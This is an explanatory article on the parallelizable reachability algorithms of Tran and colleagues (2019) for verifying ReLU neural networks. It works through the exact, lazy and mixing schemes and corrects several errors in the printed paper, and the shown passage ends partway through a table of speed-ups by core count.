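# Parallel polyhedron reachability algorithms for ReLU neural networks (Tran and colleagues, 2019)

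## Reachable sets of ReLU networks and the exact method of 2017

Parallel polyhedron reachability algorithms compute every output that a neural network can produce when its input may lie anywhere in a given region. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) introduced one exact and two approximate algorithms that can split the work across several processor cores. They are meant for verification, which here means proving that a network gives no dangerous output for any input in the region. The network might, for instance, tell an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. The paper appeared in May 2019 at FormaliSE, a conference in Montreal on formal methods in software engineering. Hoang-Dung Tran and five of the six co-authors worked at Vanderbilt University, and the sixth worked at the University of Pennsylvania. The exact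 algorithm refines a method that three of these researchers had published in December 2017.

### Networks, reachable sets and safety

In a feed-forward network, each layer sends its output only to the next. A layer with n neurons takes a vector x and computes Wx + θ, where W is a matrix of weights and θ a vector of biases. It then applies an activation function to each of the n coordinates. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer is often purely linear, with no activation function.

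The inputs of interest form a polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ b}, a convex region defined by one linear inequality per row of A. Tran and colleagues require it to be bounded. The reachable set R is the set of all outputs F(x) for x in this polyhedron, where F is the function the whole network computes. The user also specifies an unsafe region of outputs, and the network is safe if R does not intersect it. If R is a union of polyhedra and the unsafe region is also a polyhedron, this is easy to check by solving, for each polyhedron in the union, a linear program (the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities).

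Testing cannot replace this, because the region holds infinitely many inputs and a test tries finitely many. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons that computes

1000 · [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

The output is 0 everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it climbs to 1 and falls back. Testing the inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gives 101 zeros. With five inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about ten billion points and can still miss such a spike. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many simulations cannot show that a network replacing it has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

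An algorithm can return R itself or a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If R does not intersect the unsafe region, the network is safe; otherwise, some input leads to an unsafe output. An over-approximation can prove that the network is safe but not that it is unsafe, because its overlap with the unsafe region may contain only outputs that the network never produces.

The difference shows in a small network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The output is |x|, so R is the interval from 0 to 1. Each hidden neuron also ranges from 0 to 1. An analysis that keeps only these two ranges ignores that the neurons are never both positive, so it puts the output between 0 and 2. If outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, the network can be proved safe from R but not from the larger interval.

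The same network shows why an exact reachable set may consist of several polyhedra. Before the ReLU step, the two hidden neurons hold the pair (x, −x), which traces the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). ReLU maps one half of this segment onto the vertical axis and the other half onto the horizontal axis, forming an L with its corner at the origin. The point (½, ½) lies halfway between the tips of the L but not on it, so the L is not convex and no single system of linear inequalities describes it. In general, the map Wx + θ turns a polyhedron into another polyhedron, and ReLU is linear on any region where no coordinate changes sign. The output of a layer is therefore a union of polyhedra, at most one for each combination of signs that occurs, and the next layer may split each of these polyhedra again.

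### Two ways to store a polyhedron

Software can store a bounded polyhedron as a list of inequalities or as a list of vertices (corner points). Both lists describe the same set, but one can be much longer than the other. A box in d dimensions needs 2d inequalities and has 2^d vertices. That is 10 inequalities and 32 vertices in 5 dimensions, but 100 inequalities and 2^50 vertices, about 1.1 quadrillion, in 50 dimensions. Storing those 2^50 vertices at eight bytes per coordinate would take about 450 petabytes. For other polyhedra, the vertex list is the shorter one. The polyhedron whose vertices lie at distance 1 from the origin along each axis, in both directions, has 100 vertices in 50 dimensions and needs 2^50 inequalities. A program that converts the shorter list into the longer one has to write out every entry.

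Some operations in a ReLU layer are easier on a list of inequalities, and others on a list of vertices. Cutting a polyhedron where a coordinate equals zero adds only one row to the inequalities, but with vertices the program has to find all the new ones along the cut. Multiplying by a matrix is simple for vertices, since each moves separately. For inequalities it is simple only if the matrix is invertible, and a matrix that sets a coordinate to zero never is. In that case the program must eliminate a variable. The classical procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every upper bound on the variable with every lower bound, so eliminating a single variable can turn m inequalities into m²/4.

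The number of vertices depends more on the number of inputs than on the width of the layer. A set that comes from five inputs has at most five dimensions, even in a layer of 50 neurons, and the number of vertices of a five-dimensional polyhedron grows at most like the square of the number of its inequalities. A box around the same set in all 50 coordinates can have 2^50 vertices.

### The sign-pattern method

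Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, based an algorithm on the folding picture. For a layer with n neurons, it goes through all 2^n patterns p of zeros and ones. A 1 in position i means that neuron i receives a positive value, and a 0 means that it receives zero or less. Let P be the diagonal matrix with diagonal p. Multiplying by P keeps the coordinates marked 1 and sets the others to zero. Given an input polyhedron X, the algorithm carries out two steps for each pattern p.

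1. Cut the input set down to the points that produce this pattern: X(p) = {x in X : (I − P)(Wx + θ) ≤ 0 and P(Wx + θ) ≥ 0}. In the inequality form this only appends rows to A and b.
2. Apply the layer to what remains, with the negative coordinates set to zero: Y(p) = {P(Wx + θ) : x in X(p)}.

The union of all the sets Y(p) is the exact output of the layer. Each nonempty set becomes an input polyhedron for the next layer, and a linear output layer maps the sets without splitting them. In the |x| network, the pattern (1, 0) selects the inputs from 0 to 1 and yields the horizontal arm of the L, while (0, 1) selects the inputs from −1 to 0 and yields the vertical arm. The pattern (0, 0) contributes the origin, and (1, 1) contributes nothing because x and −x cannot both be positive.

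The printed paper has a slip in the second step. The text just before equation 12 correctly gives the output for a mixed pattern as P times the vector, but equation 12, the later theorems and the pseudocode all omit P. As printed, the formula can miss reachable outputs. In the |x| network, it would leave the segment unfolded, so the two hidden values would always cancel and the computed reachable set would be the single point 0. An unsafe region above 0.5 would then wrongly appear unreachable. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) extended the layer method to control loops and repeated the slip, including the matrix in one equation but omitting it two equations later.

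The program used for the 2017 paper probably did multiply by P, judging by the paper's numerical example. Xiang and colleagues randomly generated a network with 3 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 7 ReLU neurons each and 2 linear outputs, and let each input range from −1 to 1. The computed reachable set was a union of 1,250 polyhedra. They then ran 8,000 sample inputs through the network, and every output fell inside this set, which would be very unlikely if the code had skipped the zeroing. (The paper describes the samples as a grid with step 0.05, but such a grid would have more than 60,000 points; 8,000 points would mean 20 per axis, a step of about 0.1.) The sample check could have exposed a set that was too small, but not one that was too large.

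They then tested the reachable set against two unsafe regions, both squares of side 2 in the output plane. The set did not intersect the square centred on (0, 0), so the network is safe with respect to that region, but the set did intersect the square centred on (0, 5).

The 1,250 polyhedra are far fewer than the worst case for this small, untrained network. Its seven hidden layers of seven neurons allow 2^49 combinations of signs, about 563 trillion, but nearly all of them correspond to empty sets. The first layer produced 20 polyhedra out of a possible 128, and the number grew with depth. Each polyhedron can be processed independently, so the work can be divided among processors. On a laptop with a four-core processor, this cut the running time from 1,238 seconds to 705, a speed-up of about 1.8, well short of 4.

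### Searching for one bad input, and the cost of certainty

Reluplex, from earlier in 2017, answers the safety question by searching for a single input that violates the property, without building a reachable set. It extends the simplex method for linear programs. It returns a violating input if it finds one, and if it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the property holds. A reachable set takes more work to compute, but Tran and colleagues point out that it can be plotted and reused to check any number of other properties on the same inputs.

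Both approaches face the same obstacle, which is that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a given polyhedron of outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that found one quickly for every network would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast algorithm has been found in decades. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one of a clause's three alternatives is true. The 3-SAT problem then becomes whether the sum of these values over all clauses can equal the number of clauses.

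The conclusion is correct, but the original proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). First, the inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. The original construction tried to keep them near those values by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a small ε, but x = 0.5 also passes that test because both terms are zero there. Requiring the sum to equal ε leaves only 0 and 1. Second, the proof claimed that solutions are quick to check but did not rule out a violating input with impractically many digits. Sälzer and Lange proposed a different certificate, which records whether each neuron is on or off and can be checked by solving one linear program. This certificate is a sign pattern in the sense of the 2017 method, taken over all layers at once. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks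 with one hidden layer and one output.

Proving that every input is safe is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes is coNP-complete for the networks it studies. The hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. The theorem covers the worst starting network, so trained networks may still be easier to verify.

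A ReLU network with few inputs can have far fewer linear pieces than its neurons have sign patterns. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of pieces by the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer. It also shows that, under another standard assumption, algorithms that enumerate the pieces are close to the best possible. In a single layer with five inputs and 50 neurons, the neurons' 50 hyperplanes divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, but there are 2^50 sign patterns. The 2017 loop tries every pattern, including those whose regions are empty. At a thousandth of a second per pattern, it would take more than 35,000 years to pass one input polyhedron through this layer. The 2019 paper replaces the loop with an operation called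 stepReLU, which treats one neuron at a time and splits a set only where that neuron changes sign.

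## The three algorithms of 2019, worked on a small network

Tran and colleagues call their algorithms the exact, lazy-approximate and mixing schemes. The exact scheme is built on stepReLU. The lazy scheme replaces the set with a box (a hyper-rectangle) at every layer. The mixing scheme starts with the exact method and switches to the lazy one once there are too many polyhedra. The paper's running example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, is small enough to work through by hand, and two of the printed results are wrong.

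### The exact scheme

The operation stepReLU takes a polyhedron I and one neuron i, and cuts I where the coordinate xᵢ equals zero. The half with xᵢ ≥ 0 stays as it is. On the other half ReLU sets xᵢ to zero, which flattens that half onto the plane xᵢ = 0. In symbols,

ReLUᵢ(I) = (I ∩ {xᵢ ≥ 0}) ∪ Eᵢ(I ∩ {xᵢ < 0}),

where Eᵢ is the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry changed to 0. Each stepReLU changes only its own coordinate, so applying it for every neuron of a layer, in any order, gives the exact output of the layer. For each polyhedron that enters a layer, the scheme does the following.

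1. Apply the affine map Wx + b (b is the bias vector).
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate on the mapped set by linear programming. Skip every neuron whose lower bound is zero or more, because ReLU changes nothing there.
3. Take the remaining neurons one after another and apply stepReLU to every piece produced so far. If the neuron's upper bound is negative, flatten the piece without cutting it. Otherwise cut it, flatten the lower half, and drop the flattened half if the upper half contains it.

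The bounds from step 2 remain valid throughout step 3, because a stepReLU on one neuron does not change the other coordinates and cutting a set can only narrow its ranges. But the bounds may become loose, and a later cut can then leave one half empty.

The exact scheme saves the most computation over the 2017 method when few neurons change sign. If all 50 neurons of a layer keep their sign over the whole input set, the older loop still tries 2^50 patterns, while the exact scheme flattens the set at most 50 times and never cuts it. Flattening still takes a lot of computation when polyhedra are stored as inequalities, for the reasons given in the previous section.

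The program processes the polyhedra that enter a layer in a parallel loop, with each core handling one at a time. When the input is a single polyhedron, the first layer uses only one core, and the others become useful only after the first splits produce more polyhedra.

### The exact output of the example network

Before ReLU, the three hidden neurons of the example hold

z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5.

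With h = ReLU(z), the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₃ − 0.5), y₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 0.5).

Both inputs range from 0 to 2, so z₁ lies between 0.5 and 4.5, z₂ between −3 and 1, and z₃ between −0.5 and 3.5. Only neurons 2 and 3 therefore need stepReLU.

The stepReLU for neuron 2 cuts the set along x₁ − x₂ = 1 into two polyhedra, neither of which contains the other. In the first, x₁ is at least 1, so z₃ is positive. The lower half of the cut for neuron 3 is therefore empty, and the polyhedron is unchanged. The same cut divides the second polyhedron along x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. Its lower half comes from a small triangle of inputs near the origin, which ReLU flattens to the segment of points (t, 0, 0) with t from 0.5 to 1.5. The containment test drops this segment because it is an edge of the upper half. Two polyhedra remain after the hidden layer, as the paper reports.

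The outputs can be written down directly for each of the three regions of inputs:

| Inputs | Hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Outputs (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | (2x₁ + 0.5, x₁ − x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | (0, x₁ + x₂ + 2) |
| x₁ − x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 | (2x₁ + 0.5, 0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | (max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1.5), 2x₁ + 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 | (2x₁ + 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 2x₁ + 1) |

The first output is positive only where x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 1.5, in the corner of the input square around (0, 2). That corner maps to the triangle with vertices (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). All other inputs give y₁ = 0, and their second output ranges from 1 to 5. The exact reachable set is therefore the triangle together with the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 5), and the two outputs range over [0, 0.5] and [1, 5].

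Tran and colleagues print [1, 2] for the second range. This contradicts their own example, in which the input (1, 1) gives the output (0, 3), which they say is in the reachable set. Someone probably read the range off the triangle alone and overlooked the segment, which has no area and is easy to miss in a plot. In a safety check, a user who trusted [1, 2] would conclude that the second output never exceeds 4, but the input (2, 2) gives 5.

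A smaller discrepancy is that the paper reports two polyhedra in the output set, whereas following the algorithm by hand gives three. The third is the segment from (0, 3) to (0, 5), which comes from the first hidden polyhedron and lies inside the longer segment. The containment test compares only the two halves of a single cut, so it misses duplicates from different polyhedra. These duplicates do not make the result wrong, but they add work at every later layer.

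The printed pseudocode of stepReLU also has a reversed inequality. It cuts a piece if the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is at most zero, but the upper bound should be at least zero. As printed, a neuron that changes sign meets none of the three conditions, and its piece disappears. In the example, neuron 2 would leave an empty reachable set, which satisfies every safety property. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives the condition correctly, with an upper bound strictly above zero.

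The program itself evidently had the right sign. In another example, Tran and colleagues divide the input square into 256 small boxes and report 276 polyhedra after the hidden layer and 281 after the output layer. A hand count gives these numbers if the program cuts whenever the upper bound is at least zero. With a strict inequality, the count is 264 after each layer. The counts differ because when a box touches a cutting line only at a corner, the program stores that corner as a separate polyhedron, although the rest of the box already includes it.

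### The number of pieces

Each stepReLU at most doubles the number of polyhedra, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N of them. The example has five ReLU neurons, including its two outputs, so its limit is 2^5 = 32 polyhedra, but the algorithm returns three.

Part of the gap comes from the small number of inputs, as in the 50-neuron layer of the previous section. The hidden neurons change sign along three lines, which divide the input plane into seven regions, the most that three lines can form. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general limit for one layer with n neurons and d inputs, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose j" for j from 0 to d. Only three of the seven regions reach into the input square, because the line for neuron 1 misses the square and the other two lines cross outside it.

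A user cannot expect to learn the number of pieces in advance. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method for counting them would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The theorem covers the whole input space, and a small input set may intersect only a few regions, but the result makes a quick general formula for the exact scheme's running time unlikely.

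The exponential list comes from storing each polyhedron separately. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a single object, a hybrid zonotope, to represent the whole exact output. Each neuron adds four continuous variables, one variable that can only be −1 or 1, and three equations, so the object grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A safety check may still have to search through the 2^N possible settings of N two-valued variables.

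### The lazy scheme and input partition

At each layer, the lazy scheme applies the affine map, finds the smallest box around the result, and replaces every negative bound with zero. The clipped box is the input to the next layer. The scheme never cuts a set into pieces. The printed pseudocode again has its inequalities reversed, so it would set positive bounds to zero and keep negative ones.

If the input set is a box, simple arithmetic on each neuron's weights gives its smallest and largest values. This is the same calculation as interval bound propagation, a standard method that *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks as the fastest and loosest of the main ways to bound a network's output. A box loses every relation between the neurons, as in the |x| network of the previous section.

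In the example, the hidden box is [0.5, 4.5] × [0, 1] × [0, 3.5], and all three ranges are exact. The output ranges computed from it are [0, 2.5] and [0, 5], while the true ranges are [0, 0.5] and [1, 5]. The bound of 2.5 on the first output comes from combining h₁ = 0.5 with h₃ = 3.5. No input produces this combination, because neuron 1 equals 0.5 only when x₁ = 0, and neuron 3 reaches 3.5 only when both inputs are 2. The lower bound of 0 on the second output is also unreachable, because it would require x₁ = 0 for neuron 1 and x₁ = 2 for neuron 2.

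Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, reduce this loss by keeping each neuron's formula in terms of the inputs for as long as possible and using numerical bounds only where a ReLU's input may change sign. They reduce it further, as Tran and colleagues do, by dividing the input set into smaller boxes, bounding the output for each, and taking the union.

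Dividing the inputs helps because a neuron's value varies less over a small box, so impossible combinations of values widen the output range less. Wang and colleagues show that if each input range is divided into N equal parts, the excess width of the output range is at most a constant divided by N. With d inputs there are N^d boxes, so halving the bound on the excess takes four times as many boxes for two inputs and 32 times as many for five. However, the boxes are independent, so several processor cores can share the work, whereas the plain lazy scheme has only one box to process.

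Tran and colleagues divide the example's input square evenly into 16 boxes and report that the resulting ranges match the exact ones. By hand, a 4 × 4 grid gives [0, 1] for the first output, twice the true width:

| Grid | Boxes | Range of y₁ | Range of y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | [0, 2.5] | [0, 5] |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | [0, 1.5] | [1, 5] |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | [0, 1] | [1, 5] |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | [0, 0.75] | [1, 5] |
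| 16 × 16 | 256 | [0, 0.625] | [1, 5] |
| Exact scheme | | [0, 0.5] | [1, 5] |

The excess in the first output always equals the width of the boxes in the x₁ direction. The worst box is at the corner (0, 2), and its bound combines the smallest x₁ in the box, from neuron 1, with the largest, from neuron 3. These two values differ by the width of the box. No finite grid therefore reaches 0.5 exactly, and dividing the square into 16 strips instead of a 4 × 4 grid would not make the claim true. The second range is exact from the 2 × 2 grid onwards, but its value, [1, 5], also disagrees with the [1, 2] that the paper gives as exact.

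### The mixing scheme

The mixing scheme limits the number of polyhedra to a user-chosen value, Nmax. It runs the exact scheme layer by layer until the limit is reached, merges the polyhedra into Nmax boxes, and continues with the lazy scheme. In the pseudocode, a layer is handled exactly only if fewer than Nmax polyhedra enter it. After a merge there are exactly Nmax boxes, so all later layers use the lazy scheme.

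To choose which polyhedra to merge, the program first puts the smallest box around each one. For two boxes with lower bounds lbᵢ and lbⱼ and upper bounds ubᵢ and ubⱼ, all of them vectors with one entry per neuron, it computes

OLNᵢⱼ = √(‖lbᵢ − lbⱼ‖² + ‖ubᵢ − ubⱼ‖²).

It then sorts the boxes into Nmax groups with K-means, a clustering method that assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. It replaces each group with a single box that takes the smallest lower bounds and the largest upper bounds in the group, so the merged boxes contain the original polyhedra.

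Tran and colleagues call this quantity "overlapness", but it measures how far apart the corners of two boxes are, and it can rank pairs in the wrong order. For example, the intervals [0, 10] and [4, 6] are about 5.7 apart by this measure, although the first contains the second and merging them adds nothing. The intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] are only about 2.8 apart, but merging them adds the gap between 1 and 2. The measure works better for boxes of similar size, because a short distance then means that they nearly coincide. Tran and colleagues merged the 1,250 polyhedra from the example of Xiang and colleagues into 16 boxes and into 128, and judged from a plot that the fit was tight. They give no figure for the added area.

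The boxes cause the more serious loss. With Nmax = 2, the example network's hidden layer is computed exactly as two polyhedra, but the scheme then puts a box around each before the output layer. The resulting ranges are [0, 2.5] and [1, 5]. The second is exact, but the first is no better than the lazy scheme's, because the larger box again allows h₁ = 0.5 together with h₃ = 3.5. With Nmax = 3, the whole calculation is exact.

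The paper advises choosing Nmax so that the lazy scheme runs only in the last layer or the last two, where the polyhedra are most numerous and have the most inequalities. It also says that making the last layer lazy usually saves about 30% of the time and still gives precise output ranges. The ranges are precise if the program applies the last affine map to the exact polyhedra and then computes the boxes. In the example, that order gives [0, 0.5] and [1, 5]. The printed mixing algorithm loses this precision because it computes the boxes first.

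The paper demonstrates the mixing scheme on the 256 small input boxes with Nmax = 100, so more than 100 sets enter the first layer. If the program followed the pseudocode, it merged them immediately and ran both layers lazily, so the demonstration does not show the exact part of the scheme.

A more selective compromise is to decide for each neuron whether to treat it exactly or approximate it. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) limit the number of two-valued variables in a hybrid zonotope, which in effect limits how many neurons the analysis treats exactly. To choose which neurons to approximate, they rank those that can change sign, across all layers, by the area of the triangle that would replace the ReLU graph. A neuron in a late layer can therefore remain exact while one in an early layer is approximated, whereas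 the 2019 mixing scheme gives up exactness for every neuron after the switch.

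## The 2019 experiments on aircraft and digit networks

Tran and colleagues implemented the three schemes in NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. They ran the exact scheme on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft and compared all three schemes on networks that classify handwritten digits. Their measurements mostly contradict their claim that the running time falls linearly with the number of processor cores.

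### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. An early design looks up the best turn in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues explain that 45 small networks can replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes. These prototype networks became a standard test for verification methods, and MathWorks still includes them as a benchmark in its MATLAB example *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*.

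Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. The inputs are the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values. For example, it uses network N2_9 when the previous advisory was a weak left turn and vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

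Tran and colleagues tested properties 3 and 4 from the Reluplex paper. Both require the network to advise a turn when an intruder is close and directly ahead, which means "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score in that situation.

| Input | Property 3: intruder approaching | Property 4: intruder moving away, but slower |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
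| Direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.06 to 0.06 rad |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 rad | 0 |
| Own speed | at least 980 ft/s | at least 1,000 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 ft/s | 700 to 800 ft/s |

(The 2019 paper prints the second condition as θ ≤ |0.06|, which literally sets no lower bound. Katz and colleagues give both bounds.)

A network that is "safe" in this sense has passed a narrow test. The region for property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the volume of the networks' full input range. At the speeds in this region, the aircraft would pass each other in less than a second, but the three networks tested on the property apply when vertical separation will last another 10 or 100 seconds. Satisfying the property therefore shows that a network's advice is sensible in one situation, but is little evidence that the advice prevents collisions.

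To find out whether it does, an analysis has to follow the aircraft as they respond to successive advisories. Bak and Tran did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) by working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

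### Six proofs with the exact scheme

Tran and colleagues ran the exact scheme on six combinations of network and property, using a four-core desktop computer. All six were safe.

| Property | Network | Output polyhedra | Computing the set (s) | Safety check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | N2_4 | 345 | 4,635.7 | 2.17 |
| 3 | N2_9 | 188 | 2,135.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | N5_9 | 107 | 1,036.1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | N2_9 | 16 | 248.8 | 0.25 |
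| 4 | N3_8 | 295 | 3,281.5 | 1.91 |
| 4 | N5_7 | 34 | 522.0 | 0.73 |

The total times range from 249 to 4,638 seconds (about 4 to 77 minutes). They are roughly proportional to the number of polyhedra in the final set, at 10 to 16 seconds per polyhedron. With 300 hidden neurons, the worst case would be 2^300 polyhedra, so the exact scheme is practical here only because these small input regions cross few of the boundaries where neurons change sign. Network N2_9 has 188 polyhedra for property 3 but 16 for property 4, probably partly because property 4 fixes the intruder's heading, which leaves four inputs free to vary instead of five.

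The paper also reports that the scheme avoided 436 to 6,599 stepReLU operations per run. It does not report how many remained, so the proportion saved is unknown.

Katz and colleagues had already proved each property on 42 networks. Tran and colleagues tried three networks per property and do not explain how they chose them, so the results do not show how often the exact scheme would finish in a reasonable time. They also did not test a violated property, although an exact method can disprove properties as well as prove them. Katz and colleagues had found violations that could have been tested, including 35 networks that violate their property 2.

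### The case for computing the whole set

Computing a reachable set is extra work that Reluplex avoids, but it can save time when a user has several properties to check. For N2_4, computing the set took 77 minutes and checking it took about 2 seconds, so a second property on the same inputs would take seconds more. N2_9 needed two separate computations because properties 3 and 4 have different input regions.

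The paper also plots the output set for N2_9 and property 4, and the plot shows that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. The outputs have five dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot can show this only if one particular advisory always scores lower than "clear of conflict". If different advisories score lower for different inputs, the user needs the linear programs.

The exact set is also needed to measure how much other methods over-approximate. Tran and colleagues measure this for their own approximate schemes on the digit networks and leave other groups' methods to future work.

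They also argue that some properties cannot be settled from output ranges alone, and illustrate this with the tool Sherlock. Dutta, Jha and colleagues designed Sherlock to find the range of a single output to within a chosen tolerance (*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). To find the maximum, it starts from a random input and searches nearby for inputs that give higher values until it finds no more. It then uses a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) to check whether any input gives a value higher by at least the tolerance. If so, it resumes the local search from that input. Otherwise, it has found the maximum to within the tolerance.

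For N2_9 and the inputs of property 4, Tran and colleagues report these ranges from Sherlock:

| Advisory | Range of score |
|---|---|
| Weak left | −0.101 to −0.042 |
| Strong left | 1.182 to 1.263 |
| Weak right | 14.66 to 14.70 |
| Clear of conflict | 14.95 to 15.14 |
| Strong right | 15.02 to 15.07 |

These ranges prove property 4. They also show that "weak left" has the lowest score throughout the region, so the network repeats the previous advisory there.

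Tran and colleagues then test a harder case, with an unsafe region in which "strong right" scores between 15.03 and 15.04 and "strong left" satisfies 1.24 ≤ StrongLeft ≤ 1.22. No number meets the second condition, so the region is empty as printed and every network avoids it. If the two bounds were accidentally swapped, the intended region lies inside Sherlock's ranges, so Sherlock could not rule it out, as Tran and colleagues claim. They also claim that the exact reachable set misses the region, but the printed numbers are not enough to check this, and someone would have to rerun the published scripts with the corrected region.

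Even exact ranges allow impossible combinations of values, as in the |x| network, so the argument does not depend on this example. Mixed-integer programming does not have this limit, because it could include the conditions on both scores in a single search.

### Robustness on handwritten digits

To compare all three schemes, Tran and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The networks have 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single output that should equal the digit shown. For the test, they took an image of a one and let seven pixels change by up to 0.7 each on a normalised scale. A network is robust if it still recognises a one after every such change.

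The input set has only seven dimensions because the other 777 pixels stay fixed. Polyhedra become impractical when many pixels can vary. In their later paper on star sets, Tran and colleagues let all 784 pixels change and say that the polyhedron method cannot handle such inputs.

The table gives the output range and the running time on one core.

| Network | Exact | Mixing | Lazy with input partition | Lazy |
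|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 neurons, 6 layers | [0.910, 0.956], 244 s | [0, 2.308], 163 s | [0, 6.527], 0.27 s | [0, 10.22], 0.005 s |
| 250 neurons, 5 layers | [0.990, 0.993], 685 s | [0.620, 1.433], 73 s | [0.345, 2.079], 0.34 s | [0, 5.37], 0.006 s |
| 1,000 neurons, 2 layers | timed out | timed out | [0.906, 1.141], 9.6 s | [0.779, 1.258], 0.05 s |

The paper does not specify how close to 1 the output must stay. Its verdicts are consistent with a tolerance of 0.5, which would mean rounding the output to the nearest digit, but any tolerance from about 0.44 to 1.07 would give the same verdicts.

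On the network with 141 neurons, only the exact scheme proves robustness. The lazy scheme's range is more than 200 times as wide as the exact one and includes every digit. The mixing scheme saves a third of the time, but its range is still about 50 times as wide as the exact one and includes the digits 0 and 2. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the ranges stay precise when only the last layer is lazy. The paper does not report Nmax for these runs, so more than one layer may have been lazy.

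The mixing scheme does better on the network with 250 neurons. It proves robustness in 73 seconds, about nine times as fast as the exact scheme, while the lazy scheme fails even with a partition. The mixing scheme's range is still about 250 times as wide as the exact one, but the exact range is so narrow that the wider range is still enough to prove robustness.

On the largest network, neither the exact scheme nor the mixing scheme finished within the 10-minute limit. (The limit apparently did not apply everywhere, since the exact run on the network with 250 neurons took more than 11 minutes on one core.) The lazy scheme proved robustness in a twentieth of a second. It works well here because the network has only two layers, so little error builds up. Dividing the input set narrows the range by about half but is not needed for the proof.

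These results come from one image and one group of seven pixels, so they provide little evidence about how robust the networks are in general. They are more useful for comparing the schemes, and they suggest that depth is the main problem for the lazy scheme, while the exact scheme performs poorly on networks with many neurons.

### Running time and the number of cores

The introduction to the 2019 paper says that computation time "diminishes linearly" with the number of cores. This presumably means that doubling the cores halves the time. The digit networks provide a direct test, with times in seconds:

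| Scheme and network | 1 core | 2 cores | 4 cores | Speed-up on 4 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 141 neurons | 243.6 | 153.3 | 142.1 | 1.7 |
| Exact, 250 neurons | 684.6 | 328.5 | 222.8 | 3.1 |
| Mixing, 141 neurons | 163.0 | 118.7 | 114.3 | 1.4 |
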